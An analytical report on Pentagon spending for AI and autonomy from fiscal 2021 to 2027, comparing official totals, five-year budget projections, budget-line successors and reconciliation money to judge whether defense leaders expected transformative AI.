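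In late 2020, Congress ordered an inventory of all the Pentagon's AI activities, including the budget line and planned funding for each. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center delivered a first version in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined this version, which listed 685 projects and budget line items. GAO's February 2022 companion report on weapon systems, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, breaks them down by service: 232 in the Army, 215 in the Navy, 33 in the Marine Corps, 80 in the Air Force and Space Force together, and 125 elsewhere. Research accounts funded 602 of the total, and procurement accounts funded 83.

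It would be surprising if the Air Force and Space Force really did only a third as much AI work as the Army. The services may have split their work into projects of different sizes or defined AI differently.

The inventory left out all classified work and everything funded through operation and maintenance (O&M), because the budget documents for those were not fully machine-readable. GAO notes that it therefore omitted the AI center's own operating budget. Officials could not estimate how many other activities they had missed. Omitting O&M would matter more in later years, since that account often pays for commercial AI subscriptions.

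There was no dollar total. AI has no line of its own in the budget, and the center described it to Congress as a capability embedded in other systems, which makes it hard to track. The documents officials could search often did not show how much of a project's cost was for AI. For example, if the Army were spending $300 million on a vehicle, including $5 million for software that recognizes targets, an official compiling an AI total could enter $5 million, $300 million or nothing, and defend any of the three. GAO concluded that the department was "unable to identify the overall funding directed toward AI".

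The Pentagon nevertheless published its $874 million figure in May 2021, a month after the inventory. The figure may have been a careful count of part of the department's AI work, but it can't have been a reliable total. This weakens the case for a doubling more than any problem with the later, more reliable figure of $1.8 billion does.

GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or consistent way to identify, track or report it. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had officially defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. That definition is broad enough to include a program that sorts drone footage, a speech recognizer and a frontier model. Congress wrote a different definition into the FY2021 authorization act, based on systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals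 that people set, but the department was still using its own as of September 2021. Neither definition would help a reader isolate spending on general-purpose models.

The AI center sorted activities in the inventory into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", following a recommendation from the National Security Commission on AI, a panel Congress set up to study AI. GAO left the detailed definitions out of its public report because the Pentagon considers them sensitive. Judging by their names, the groups are probably AI itself, systems that use it, and the data and computing that support it. If so, the third group has no obvious limit, since almost any server or database could one day support AI. It is unclear which of the three groups the $1.8 billion includes.

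The Pentagon has since dealt with most of these complaints, at least on paper, and GAO's tracking page lists six of its seven recommendations as implemented. On 1 September 2023 the CDAO issued a memo on common terminology for data and AI. Officials also told GAO that they would base their AI terms on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards agency. After an executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon how it planned to capture its AI investments, and the Pentagon replied with a roadmap of tasks and dates. GAO accepted the roadmap as meeting its recommendation on the inventory. The remaining recommendation, for guidance on which office is responsible for what, was still open as of August 2025.

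A roadmap toward an inventory is far from a finished inventory, though, and a memo on vocabulary does not explain how much of a vehicle's cost to count as AI. Six months after the terminology memo, officials could not list the contents of the FY2025 total. The difficulty also seems to have persisted despite the fixes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at federal agencies found AI costs hard to understand, and the Pentagon was among the five agencies GAO interviewed.

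### Another AI figure for the same year

In May 2023 the Pentagon published a separate overview of its FY2024 budget for information technology and cyberspace, a $58.5 billion subset of the full request. The Department of Defense's *President’s Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023) puts AI at $941 million, about half the figure the department had announced two months earlier. The Army accounts for $241 million, the Navy for $63 million, the Air Force for $69 million, and defense-wide offices for the other $568 million.

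Most of the explanation for the gap between the $941 million and $1.8 billion figures is in a footnote. The $941 million covers only unclassified technology budgets, while the CDAO supplies the department's full AI total, which includes "embedded AI" that the technology budget does not capture. The Pentagon's financial rules exempt organizations from reporting software inside weapon systems as information technology, on the grounds that it is hard to pick out in the budget. If the $1.8 billion includes all of the $941 million, about $860 million lies outside the technology budget, much of it presumably in weapons and other equipment. That portion also depends most on judgments about how much of a system counts as AI.

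The same document has a pie chart of the technology budget by priority, in which the AI slice is labeled "$365", supposedly in millions. The four slices add up to $58.5 billion only if the labels are in thousands, which makes AI $365,000. The chart's cloud computing slice is about $333 million, although the text puts total cloud funding at $2.3 billion, so the chart seems to count both categories much more narrowly. Someone who took each figure at face value could cite official documents for a Pentagon FY2024 AI request of $1.8 billion, $941 million or $365,000.

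The $941 million offers a second way to look at the apparent doubling, because it is only 8 percent more than the $874 million requested for FY2022. If the FY2022 figure came mainly from technology budgets, funding for the same kind of AI work grew by less than inflation and by much less than research funding as a whole. There is some reason to think it did, since the AI center drew on technology-budget reports when it built its inventory. But only 135 of the 685 activities in the inventory had appeared in the previous technology budget, so the center clearly used other sources too, and nobody has published the list behind the $874 million.

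Actual growth over the two years could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over 100 percent. A figure in the middle seems most likely, with a good part of the reported increase coming from a new office that counted more things. The doubling came too early to be a response to ChatGPT.

### Why the fiscal 2025 figure was flat

The FY2025 request is more interesting as evidence of expectations because leaders had about nine months to react between the release of GPT-4 and the usual December handover to the White House. They could have asked for more AI money in that time, but the published total did not change.

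Officials blamed the flat AI total on the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which President Biden signed in June 2023. The act suspended the limit on government borrowing in exchange for caps on discretionary spending, with automatic cuts if Congress exceeded them. The Pentagon's request could grow by only 0.9 percent. Officials told DefenseScoop that AI remained a top priority and that the flat total did not reflect a change in how they saw it. A spokesperson said that the department had protected readiness and people and had trimmed programs that would deliver nothing until the 2030s. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the budget would have to grow in later years.

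The cap fully explains a flat total budget, but it explains a flat AI budget only if the Department of Defense had no room to move money between programs. Other parts of the same request changed quite a lot. The table compares figures from the department's two overview books, except for the last row, which comes from Albon's *Pentagon trims tech research funding request; AI, networking flat*.

| Item | FY2024 request ($ billion) | FY2025 request ($ billion) | Change |
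|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.8 | 1.8 | None visible |
| Six main nuclear weapon systems | 18.7 | 22.2 | +19% |
| Cyberspace | 13.5 | 14.5 | +7% |
| Space | 33.3 | 33.7 | +1% |
| All RDT&E | 145.0 | 143.2 | −1% |
| Science and technology (early-stage research) | 17.8 | 17.2 | −3% |
| Microelectronics | 2.6 | 2.5 | −4% |
| Missile defense | 29.8 | 28.4 | −5% |
| Office of Strategic Capital | 0.115 | 0.144 | +25% |

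The Pentagon's total for nuclear modernization rose from $37.7 billion to $49.2 billion, but the six systems it itemized account for only $3.5 billion of that $11.5 billion increase. The rest may be other nuclear work or a broader count, so the table uses only the itemized systems. Most of their growth was for the Columbia-class submarine, which leaders had committed to years earlier.

Cyberspace is the most useful comparison because it is also largely software and people. Its request rose by about $1 billion under the same cap, more than half of the AI total. The request for the Office of Strategic Capital, which tries to attract private investment in technologies the military needs, rose by a quarter. Outside technology, the department asked for $547 million for suicide prevention, including an increase of $261 million to carry out an independent review's recommendations. A small budget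 line could therefore grow a lot that year if leaders decided it should.

Raising the AI request by 10 percent would have cost $180 million, or about 2 percent of the $7.8 billion by which the whole request grew. There was also little sign that Congress would have objected. Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024* reports that Senate appropriators had proposed adding $281 million to the previous year's AI request. The official reason for the cuts also doesn't fit AI very well. Leaders said they were favoring what could help the force soon over what would arrive in the 2030s, and software is one of the few things a military can field within a year or two.

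So the cap is at most half of the explanation. Officials could fairly say AI did better than early-stage research, which shrank, and by "priority" they may have meant only protection from cuts. But they did not treat AI as more urgent than the year before, at least in the money they labeled as AI.

The flat total may be weak evidence of officials' expectations, since budget lines usually stay flat. The total was also rounded to $1.8 billion, so it could have risen or fallen by several percent without changing the reported figure. Officials could not say what the figure included, so outsiders can't check that it covered the same programs in both years.

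Suppose a reader thinks a flat total was 80 percent likely if leaders had ordinary expectations of AI, and 50 percent likely if they expected it to transform war and the economy. Both numbers are guesses, and the 50 percent allows for leaders who expected a transformation but meant to let private firms pay for it. If the reader began with a 30 percent chance that leaders expected transformative AI, the flat total should lower it to about 21 percent. That is a real drop, but one good piece of evidence on the other side could reverse it.

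Leaders were also enthusiastic about Replicator, which the total may not include. Hicks had announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of fairly cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 to offset China's larger forces. The Department of Defense featured Replicator prominently in the FY2025 overview book, but noted that it was not a program with its own funding line. It was meant to speed up work on systems the services were already developing or buying. Albon reported that the first systems were largely classified and that the department was still waiting for Congress to pass the FY2024 money to build them. The public budget did not show Replicator's cost or whether any of it was in the $1.8 billion. Autonomy did not get its own total until the FY2026 request.

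## What the five-year plans projected for AI programs

The five-year plan is the only part of the Pentagon's budget that gives figures for future years, which makes it the closest the budget comes to a forecast. The FY2024 plan projected that funding for the main AI development line would fall by more than a third by FY2028. Taken literally, that would mean planners in early 2023 expected AI to need less money over time.

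The "Green Book", a set of Pentagon funding tables, includes department-wide estimates of future costs (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The justification books contain projections for individual research lines. HigherGov, a commercial site that compiles government data, reproduces these projections for four lines named for AI or for the CDAO, the Pentagon's data and AI office. The largest line, which pays for "demonstration and validation", is in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*. The others are in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies* and *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*.

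| Budget line ($ million) | FY2024 request | FY2025 plan | FY2026 plan | FY2027 plan | FY2028 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 615.2 | 595.9 | 599.0 | 384.2 | 392.2 |
| Army AI technologies | 24.1 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Army AI advanced technologies | 13.2 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| CDAO activities (management support) | 17.2 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
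| Total | 669.8 | 643.5 | 640.7 | 427.1 | 436.8 |

The FY2024 requests for the first three lines match the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2023), the official list of research lines, to the nearest thousand dollars. The R-1 stops at the request year, so the projections come from HigherGov's copy.

The four lines come to about 37 percent of the $1.8 billion AI total for FY2024, if that total includes all of them. The CDAO's main line would fund better data, analytics, planning tools, and computing power for testing AI systems. One project would analyze aviation accidents. The Army wanted software to recognize targets by combining data from several sensors, predict when equipment will need repair, and help intelligence analysts with routine work. The Army and the CDAO chose most of these projects before ChatGPT came out. The descriptions suggest that the planners were not thinking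 about general AI, which is different from considering it and expecting little from it.

### The plan made after GPT-4

The FY2025 plan is a better test, because the Pentagon published it in March 2024, a year after the release of GPT-4. The FY2025 edition of HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists a request of $371.8 million for the CDAO's main line, 38 percent below the $595.9 million planned a year earlier. Under the plan, the line would then grow about 1.4 percent a year, probably less than inflation, to $392.9 million in FY2029.

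The planners had already scheduled a large drop for FY2027. They moved it two years earlier and kept the projections for FY2027 and FY2028 within about 2 percent of the old ones.

The drop probably overstates any cut to AI work. The line's request fell by $243 million from one year to the next while the Pentagon's AI total stayed at $1.8 billion, so either other AI lines grew or some of the money moved to other lines. Some money likely moved, because there are two new lines, one for Alpha-1, a set of shared services for developing AI, and one for JADC2, the effort to connect sensors and weapons. Neither line was in the FY2024 request, but both appear in the Pentagon's later record of FY2024 funding.

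### How the later requests compare

The table follows these lines through the FY2027 request. Its figures come from the 2023 list, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). "Actual" is the department's later record of a year's funding. The FY2026 and FY2027 figures include one-time money from reconciliation.

| Year and type of figure ($ million) | CDAO demonstration and validation | Alpha-1 | JADC2 development |
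|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 request | 615.2 | No line | No line |
| FY2024 actual | 340.9 | 52.9 | 359.1 |
| FY2025 actual | 330.3 | 48.5 | 413.2 |
| FY2026 request | 9.2 | 582.6 | 297.8 |
| FY2026 provided | 14.1 | 645.9 | 568.6 |
| FY2027 request | 11.2 | 1,469.8 | 2,109.9 |

The JADC2 line probably belongs to the CDAO too, since a CDAO organization chart (2025) includes a unit for advanced command and control. The line is still a poor measure of AI spending, because connecting sensors and weapons takes a lot of ordinary networking.

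The CDAO's main line almost disappeared in FY2026, most likely because the Pentagon moved the work and changed the label. The request for the main line was about $374 million below what Congress had provided the year before, while the yearly request for Alpha-1 was about $389 million above its previous level. Alpha-1 had also been among the things the main line paid for in the FY2025 request, according to HigherGov's description.

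The main line's money may also have gone to a new line called Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities. That line received $387.2 million in FY2026, and the Pentagon requested $481.8 million for it in FY2027. Its title would suit Advana, the department's data and analytics platform, which the main line had also funded. The R-1 lists don't show whether the money went to one of the two lines or was split between them.

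The error of a projection is the later request divided by the planned figure, minus one. A negative error means the Pentagon asked for less than it had planned. All planned figures below are from the FY2024 request.

| Budget line ($ million) | FY2026 plan | FY2026 request | Error | FY2027 plan | FY2027 request | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation alone | 599.0 | 9.2 | −98% | 384.2 | 11.2 | −97% |
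| The same line plus Alpha-1 | 599.0 | 591.8 | −1% | 384.2 | 1,481.0 | +286% |
| Army AI technologies | 22.2 | 13.7 | −38% | 22.5 | 0 | −100% |
| Army AI advanced technologies | 14.1 | 20.5 | +45% | 14.7 | 0 | −100% |
| CDAO activities | 5.5 | 0 | −100% | 5.7 | 0 | −100% |

The close match between the FY2026 request, with Alpha-1 included, and the plan looks like luck. It depends on $140.7 million of reconciliation money that nobody could have planned for in 2023. Without that money, the request is 25 percent below the plan. The comparison also leaves out Enterprise Platforms. If Enterprise Platforms is also a successor to the old line, the FY2027 request for the old line's work was $1.96 billion, about five times the plan.

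The FY2027 projection was far too low if the reader counts the successor lines, and far too high otherwise. Including them is much more accurate, and by that count planners badly underestimated how much the Pentagon would soon want for AI development. Their projections also included nothing like the separate $46 billion request for computing in FY2027, which is more than a hundred times what they projected for the four lines that year.

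The Army's request shows why the title of a single budget line is weak evidence. The Army requested nothing in FY2027 for its three research lines named for AI, including one for basic research. Congress had given the three lines $68.2 million the year before. The Army is unlikely to have lost interest in AI in the same year that the Pentagon's AI requests grew so much. The work may have moved to lines with other names or to other offices, or the Army may have decided that companies now do this research better.

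Some of the growth beyond the plan had little to do with AI. Between FY2024 and FY2027, the Pentagon's whole RDT&E request grew 2.4 times, from $145.0 billion to $343.7 billion. The CDAO's main line and Alpha-1 together also grew to 2.4 times the original request, or 3.2 times with Enterprise Platforms. This comparison slightly understates AI's relative growth, because two lines, for autonomous warfare and for the industrial base, account for $96 billion of the FY2027 research request. Without them, the total grew to about 1.7 times its FY2024 size. AI development at the CDAO therefore grew faster than most research, but much less than the Alpha-1 line alone, which rose 30-fold between FY2025 and FY2027.

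### Forecast or formula

The flat projections may mean that planners expected no surge in AI. They could put a surge into the plan when they expected one. Funding for the Air Force's part of the JADC2 effort, covered in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* (2023), was to rise from $500.6 million in FY2024 to $951.4 million in FY2026 before falling back. The 36 percent drop in the CDAO's main line in FY2027 also looks deliberate, since no routine adjustment would cut a program that much in one year.

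The other reading is that staff fill in the later years by formula and senior leaders hardly look at them. In the FY2024 plan, the CDAO's main line grows by 2.1 percent from FY2027 to FY2028, and its activities line grows by 2.0 percent. A general research line, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Applied Research for the Advancement of S&T Priorities* (2023), grows by 2.1 or 2.2 percent in each of the last three years. These increases look like an allowance for inflation. The Army's AI lines don't fit this pattern, since they change by −1 and +12 percent in the final year.

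The errors would suggest that AI in particular had surprised the planners if the plans were poor forecasts only for AI, but would mostly reflect the weakness of five-year plans in general if they were poor forecasts for everything. Three budget lines not named for AI offer a rough check. The first is the general research line. The second, which develops technology for testing weapons, is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology* (2023). The third pays for operational testing, and its projection comes from the Department of Defense's FY2025 justification book (2024), so the planners had to look only two years ahead.

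The last column shows the error of a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the FY2027 request will equal the request in the year of the plan.

| Budget line ($ million) | Planned for FY2027 | FY2027 request | Error of the plan | Error if assumed flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General applied research | 69.9 | 59.6 | −15% | −11% |
| Operational testing | 137.8 | 101.4 | −26% | −26% |
| Technology for testing weapons | 250.2 | 3,834.1 | +1,433% | +1,010% |
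| CDAO main line plus Alpha-1 | 384.2 | 1,481.0 | +286% | +141% |

The largest error by far is in a line not named for AI. The other two comparison lines were below plan, even though the total research budget had more than doubled. In all four cases, assuming no change would have been at least as accurate as the plan. The three comparison lines are a small, non-random sample, but they don't suggest that the planners were unusually bad at foreseeing AI.

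The second reading therefore seems mostly right for the years furthest out. Near-term figures reflect real decisions, as the Air Force program shows, while the last year or two often seem to be the previous figure plus inflation. Offices also have a reason to leave out large increases even if they expect to need them. The plan has to fit within the money that leaders think will be available, so an office that wanted an extra $1 billion for AI in FY2028 would have had to take it from another office's program, years before it could show why it needed the money.

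A flat plan is still slight evidence that leaders did not expect transformative AI, because leaders who expected it by 2028 could have insisted on a different figure. One guess is that a flat plan was 85 percent likely if leaders had ordinary expectations and 70 percent likely if they expected transformative AI. On those numbers, a reader who initially put the chance that leaders expected it at 30 percent should lower that to about 26 percent. The flat AI total for FY2025 came from the same budget cycle and was subject to the same spending cap, so the plan and the total should not count as separate evidence.

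### The plans for fiscal 2026 and 2027

It is unclear whether the FY2026 request included figures for later years. The FY2025 justification books had columns running to FY2029, but the FY2026 edition of HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* stops at FY2026. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon left the later years out, because the request for that line was zero and a line that is ending would have no later figures anyway.

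The Department of War's R-1 for FY2027 shows how much the department wanted for Alpha-1 but not how long it meant the increase to last. The type of funding partly indicates this. Of the $1,469.8 million requested, $500 million was to come through reconciliation. The other $969.8 million was ordinary yearly funding, more than double the yearly funding requested for Alpha-1 in FY2026. The requests for JADC2 development and Enterprise Platforms were entirely for yearly funding. Most of the growth was therefore in yearly funding, which an office can hope to keep in later years.

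## The first autonomy category, in the fiscal 2026 request

When the Pentagon presented its FY2026 request in June 2025, a reporter asked for the total AI request and how it compared with the previous year's. The official leading the briefing instead gave a total for autonomy, $13.4 billion, and said this was the first year the department was "calling out specifically our autonomy line in its own section" (Department of Defense, *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*).

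Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater vehicles and $210 million for ground vehicles. The other $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities", chiefly software that lets the vehicles steer themselves and work together. The transcript gives the underwater figure as "$7.34 million", but Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* has $734 million. The parts add up to a little over $13.2 billion, and rounding could be just enough to explain the difference from the total.

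Vehicles therefore made up about 90 percent of the category. When another reporter later asked how much the Pentagon was spending on offensive drones, the official pointed to the same $13.4 billion and said it was "largely geared towards those platforms".

The closest thing to an AI share of the category is the $1.2 billion for software, about 9 percent of the total. Press coverage also mentioned $200 million for AI and automation technology, but in the transcript that money is part of a package to help the department pass a financial audit by the end of 2028. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported it directly after the autonomy figures, which makes it look like the AI share of the drone money, at about 1.5 percent of the total.

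The category was also less new than the official suggested. The Department of Defense's *FY 2020 Budget Rollout Brief*, from 2019, lists separate totals of $3.7 billion for "Unmanned / Autonomous" and $927 million for AI and machine learning.

### A total without a budget line

Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, an analysis for the trade publication Inside Defense, found the $13.4 billion spread over 348 lines, averaging about $39 million each. The Pentagon had just over 2,000 procurement and research lines that year, so roughly one in six had some connection with autonomy. MeriTalk incorrectly described the money as "a separate budget line for autonomy and AI systems".

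Sherman got the number by searching the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". This search picks up lines that mention autonomy only in passing and can miss lines that only use the word "unmanned". Two weeks earlier, *DOD drone spending surges across 214 budget lines* (Sherman, 2025) had counted at least 214 lines for drones and defenses against them. The exact number depends on the search terms, but both counts show that the funding is spread over more than one line.

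The Department of Defense's FY2026 overview book gives the autonomy category only one bullet point, worded "autonomous and remotely operated systems". The department's *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System* (2025), which groups major weapons by type, has no chapter on autonomy, although it gained one on hypersonic weapons that year.

The total is weak evidence of expectations because no single office was behind it. It reflects hundreds of smaller decisions made for different reasons. Only the decision to add up the budget lines and announce the total clearly came from the top, which suggests that leaders wanted to be seen backing drones. The Pentagon did not seek autonomy money on this scale for a single office until the FY2027 request, which included up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to DefenseScoop (2026).

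### Old programs and new ones

Much of the money was for aircraft that the Pentagon had been developing or flying for years. The table shows the largest drone aircraft programs in the Department of Defense's book of weapon costs. The FY2019 figures come from *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (Gettinger 2018) and include some construction funding.

| Program ($ million) | FY2019 request | FY2025 provided | FY2026 request |
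|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based refueling drone | 756 | 425 | 1,142 |
| Triton and Global Hawk, large surveillance drones | 1,416 | 705 | 691 |
| MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone | 1,437 | 278 | 340 |
| MQ-1C Gray Eagle, the Army's smaller relative of the Reaper | 262 | 285 | 16 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly with crewed fighters | None | 712 | 804 |

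Four of the five programs were under way by 2018, and they account for nearly three-quarters of the $3.0 billion requested for the group in FY2026. The exception is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose development the Air Force has funded since FY2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. It is also the program in the table that most needs good AI, because a fighter pilot can't fly several other aircraft by hand during a battle.

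The Army's small drones were the clearest case of rapid growth. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* puts the Army's request for them at $726 million, plus $56 million for research, compared with $98.4 million the year before. Some of these drones are cheap quadcopters that a soldier flies through a video headset, copied from the ones both sides use in Ukraine. The Army wants later batches to cost less than $2,000 each. The quadcopters need little AI, and the war is enough to explain the sudden interest.

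The largest item at sea was $1.19 billion for medium-sized unmanned surface vessels, most of it new money. The Navy had already been planning a "ghost fleet" of unmanned ships for about six years. In 2025 it dropped the existing designs as too expensive and started again with a simpler vessel that carries its weapons in shipping containers.

The five aircraft programs and the Army's small drones account for about $3.8 billion of the $9.4 billion requested for aircraft. The rest is presumably spread across many smaller budget lines, and some of it may be for secret aircraft.

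The Pentagon did not give a comparable FY2025 total for the category, so the amount of new money has to be estimated. The Navy was the only service to give a comparison at the briefing. Its share was $5.3 billion, up $2.2 billion from FY2025, so about 42 percent of it was new. If the same proportion held across the department, about $5.6 billion of the $13.4 billion was new. That estimate is probably too high, because the Navy was to receive unusually large one-time sums for vessels. Adding up only the easily identified increases, for the Navy, the Army's small drones and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, gives about $3 billion.

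These figures suggest that roughly 60 to 80 percent of the category was existing spending under a new heading. This doesn't mean that officials disguised anything, since the official called the section new but didn't say the money was new.

The total looks even more ordinary when the comparison goes back to FY2019. Gettinger, then at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, reviewed more than 300 lines in that year's request and found $9.39 billion for drones and related technology. The table excludes his $1.05 billion for defenses against drones because officials gave a separate figure for those in FY2026.

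| Part ($ billion) | FY2019, Gettinger's count | FY2026, official total |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.05 | 9.4 |
| Surface and underwater vessels | 0.98 | 2.43 |
| Ground vehicles | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Software, teaming and swarms | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| Total | 8.34 | 13.4 |
| Share of all procurement and research requested | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The drone total and the Pentagon's whole request for procurement and research both grew by about 60 percent in seven years. The match is partly coincidental, since Gettinger counted some things that the official total may leave out, such as target drones. Still, it is hard to find a surge in these numbers. The mix did change, with funding for the three groups of surveillance drones in the earlier table falling from about $3.1 billion to $1.0 billion and funding for vessels more than doubling.

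The fall in ground vehicle funding is relevant here because driving across rough country is one of the harder jobs for AI. In May 2025 the Pentagon canceled the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, which it said was too expensive and slow to develop. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the program had plenty of good prototypes but had trouble mainly with software and radio links. Leaders who expected AI to improve very quickly might have kept the vehicles and waited for better software, or they might equally have canceled an overpriced vehicle and bought a cheaper one later. The Army began looking for a cheaper vehicle that August.

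### How much depended on one-time money

The Department of Defense's figures for the category combine yearly funding with the one-time money it expected from the 2025 reconciliation bill, and officials did not say how much came from each. The department's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists the one-time requests item by item, which makes it possible to estimate the split.

| One-time request | $ million |
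|---|---|
| Medium unmanned surface vessels | 1,191 |
| Small unmanned surface vessels | 809 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 678 |
| Unmanned underwater vessels | 431 |
| Cheap, expendable autonomous systems | 359 |
| Wave-powered underwater vehicles | 250 |
| Maritime robotics and supporting technology | 188 |
| AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | 145 |
| Long-endurance surveillance drones | 120 |
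| MQ-25 production | 100 |
| One-way attack drones with advanced autonomy | 50 |
| Proving ground for robotic systems | 34 |
| Total | 4,355 |

The total is about a third of the category. That share can't be exact, because the two surface-vessel items come to $2.0 billion and the whole category has only $1.7 billion for surface vessels. Either some of that money fell outside the category or the figures changed after the briefing. Capping surface vessels at $1.7 billion lowers the one-time share to about 30 percent, still well above the 23 percent for all procurement and research.

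Newer programs depended much more on the one-time reconciliation money than older ones. Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025) reports that the main development line for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft would get $789.4 million with reconciliation and $111 million without it, the latter about $600 million less than the year before. Small and medium underwater vehicles had $4.8 million in the yearly request and $137.2 million from reconciliation. The MQ-25, by contrast, would have kept more than 90 percent of its money if the reconciliation bill had failed.

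One-time requests for the Navy's unmanned vessels and aircraft came to about $3.0 billion, more than the $2.2 billion increase the Navy announced. Some of that money may have been for other offices, but the Navy's yearly funding for unmanned systems seems not to have grown.

None of this proves that leaders saw autonomy as a passing interest. They wrote the request assuming the bill would pass, so they had little reason to pay for the same drone twice. The official at the briefing also argued that one-time money was a stronger signal to companies because it would arrive sooner and stay available longer than yearly money. That argument is convenient for someone defending the plan, but it has some merit, since a company building a factory does care whether the money expires. Interest in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft did last, as the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying them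 in FY2027.

The FY2026 request came without the five-year plan that would normally show whether the Pentagon meant to keep spending this much on drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon formally unveils $961.6 billion budget for 2026, with reconciliation help* reports that the department had not yet put one together, and a Navy official at the briefing said the detailed budget books would cover a single year.

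### Why the AI and autonomy totals do not form a trend

The Pentagon's last published AI total was $1.8 billion, for FY2025. Comparing the $13.4 billion with that total would wrongly suggest that spending rose more than sevenfold in a year. The official's answer made this mistake easy, because the reporter had asked about AI and how the request compared with 2025.

The $13.4 billion autonomy total and the $1.8 billion AI total cover different things. A ground crew flies the Reaper drone over a satellite link, so it fits the official description of "remotely operated" systems, and its whole cost can count toward the autonomy total even if no AI is involved. A program that uses AI to search the Reaper's video for vehicles would belong in the AI total, and probably not in the autonomy total. The AI total also covered staff training and data management, which are unrelated to drones.

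Some spending belongs in both totals, such as the $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems. Nobody has published the size of the overlap, so the two totals can't be added together.

Spending totals for earlier budgets vary widely with the choice of words. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* searched that year's documents for AI terms and found about $3.4 billion in matching activities across the military services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the research agency DARPA. With "autonomy" and "autonomous" added, the search returned $7.9 billion across the department. The Pentagon's own two totals that year added up to $4.6 billion. Even a series of autonomy totals alone would be unreliable, because Gettinger's count a year earlier was more than twice the official FY2020 figure of $3.7 billion.

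The fiscal 2026 request still included money for AI, although it gave no AI total. The one-time requests included $500 million for AI at Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, and $250 million for an "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Together with the $145 million for drones and naval systems, these come to $895 million, about half of the previous year's AI total. AI spending probably rose in fiscal 2026, but the official figures are not enough to calculate the increase.

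### AI without a price

The AI paragraph in the FY2026 overview book's section on critical technologies contains no dollar figure. It describes AI as "not a single technology to develop, but rather an overlaying capability" that will spread through every system. The same section lists $2.9 billion for microelectronics, $223.7 million for an office that works on lasers and microwave weapons, $190.2 million for biotechnology and $59.5 million for a quantum technology program. It lists no amounts for hypersonic weapons or space technology, but the book gives them elsewhere.

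The Pentagon may have dropped the total because AI had become too widespread to count. The rest of the book offers some support for this, since it mentions AI in its passages on cyber operations, special operations forces and weapons testing. The uses listed for cyber operations alone are many, from hunting for intruders to finding weaknesses in other AI systems. When the reporter asked about AI, the Navy official at the briefing also said that it was in many of the service's weapons. The Pentagon had struggled to define and count AI for years, so dropping the total could have been a belated admission that it couldn't do so reliably.

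But the Pentagon gave totals for other widespread technologies. The book calls microelectronics fundamental to "virtually every military system" and still gives a total for them, and officials added up autonomy funding across 348 budget lines. The book's quantum figure is only partial, since it covers one program and leaves out DARPA's work. The book could have given a partial figure for AI too, such as the request for Alpha-1, the shared AI development services, which was nearly ten times as large as the request for the quantum program.

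That makes the other explanation more likely, at least in a mild form: the Pentagon wanted AI for things it already cared about, not as a priority of its own. The book's example of what AI can do is to connect sensors to weapons so that forces can strike distant targets. The one-time requests also support this explanation, since all three AI items appear under the heading "Low-Cost Weapons". But that heading came from Congress, and the Pentagon had based most of the one-time request on a House committee's draft, so this is weaker evidence of the department's priorities than it seems.

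Officials may also have left the figure out because they were rushed. The new administration had only a few months to rework the budget, and a figure that officials had found hard to explain was easy to drop. If so, the omission is nearly meaningless as evidence. But haste doesn't explain why the official answered a question about AI with a total for drones. That answer would be natural for someone who thought of AI mainly as a way to guide drones, but an official who expected general AI to transform war within ten years would probably have said more.

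The $13.4 billion should hardly change a reader's estimate of whether leaders expected transformative AI. Drones had proved effective in Ukraine, a new president had taken office, and Congress was about to provide a lot of extra money, so a large drone request was very likely whatever anyone believed about AI. The absence of an AI total is slightly better evidence, and it counts against the idea that leaders expected transformative AI. It is still weak, partly because the overview book's paragraph on AI says the Pentagon should use private companies' innovation and investment, so leaders may have been counting on those companies to do the research.

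## What the Pentagon pays for access to frontier models

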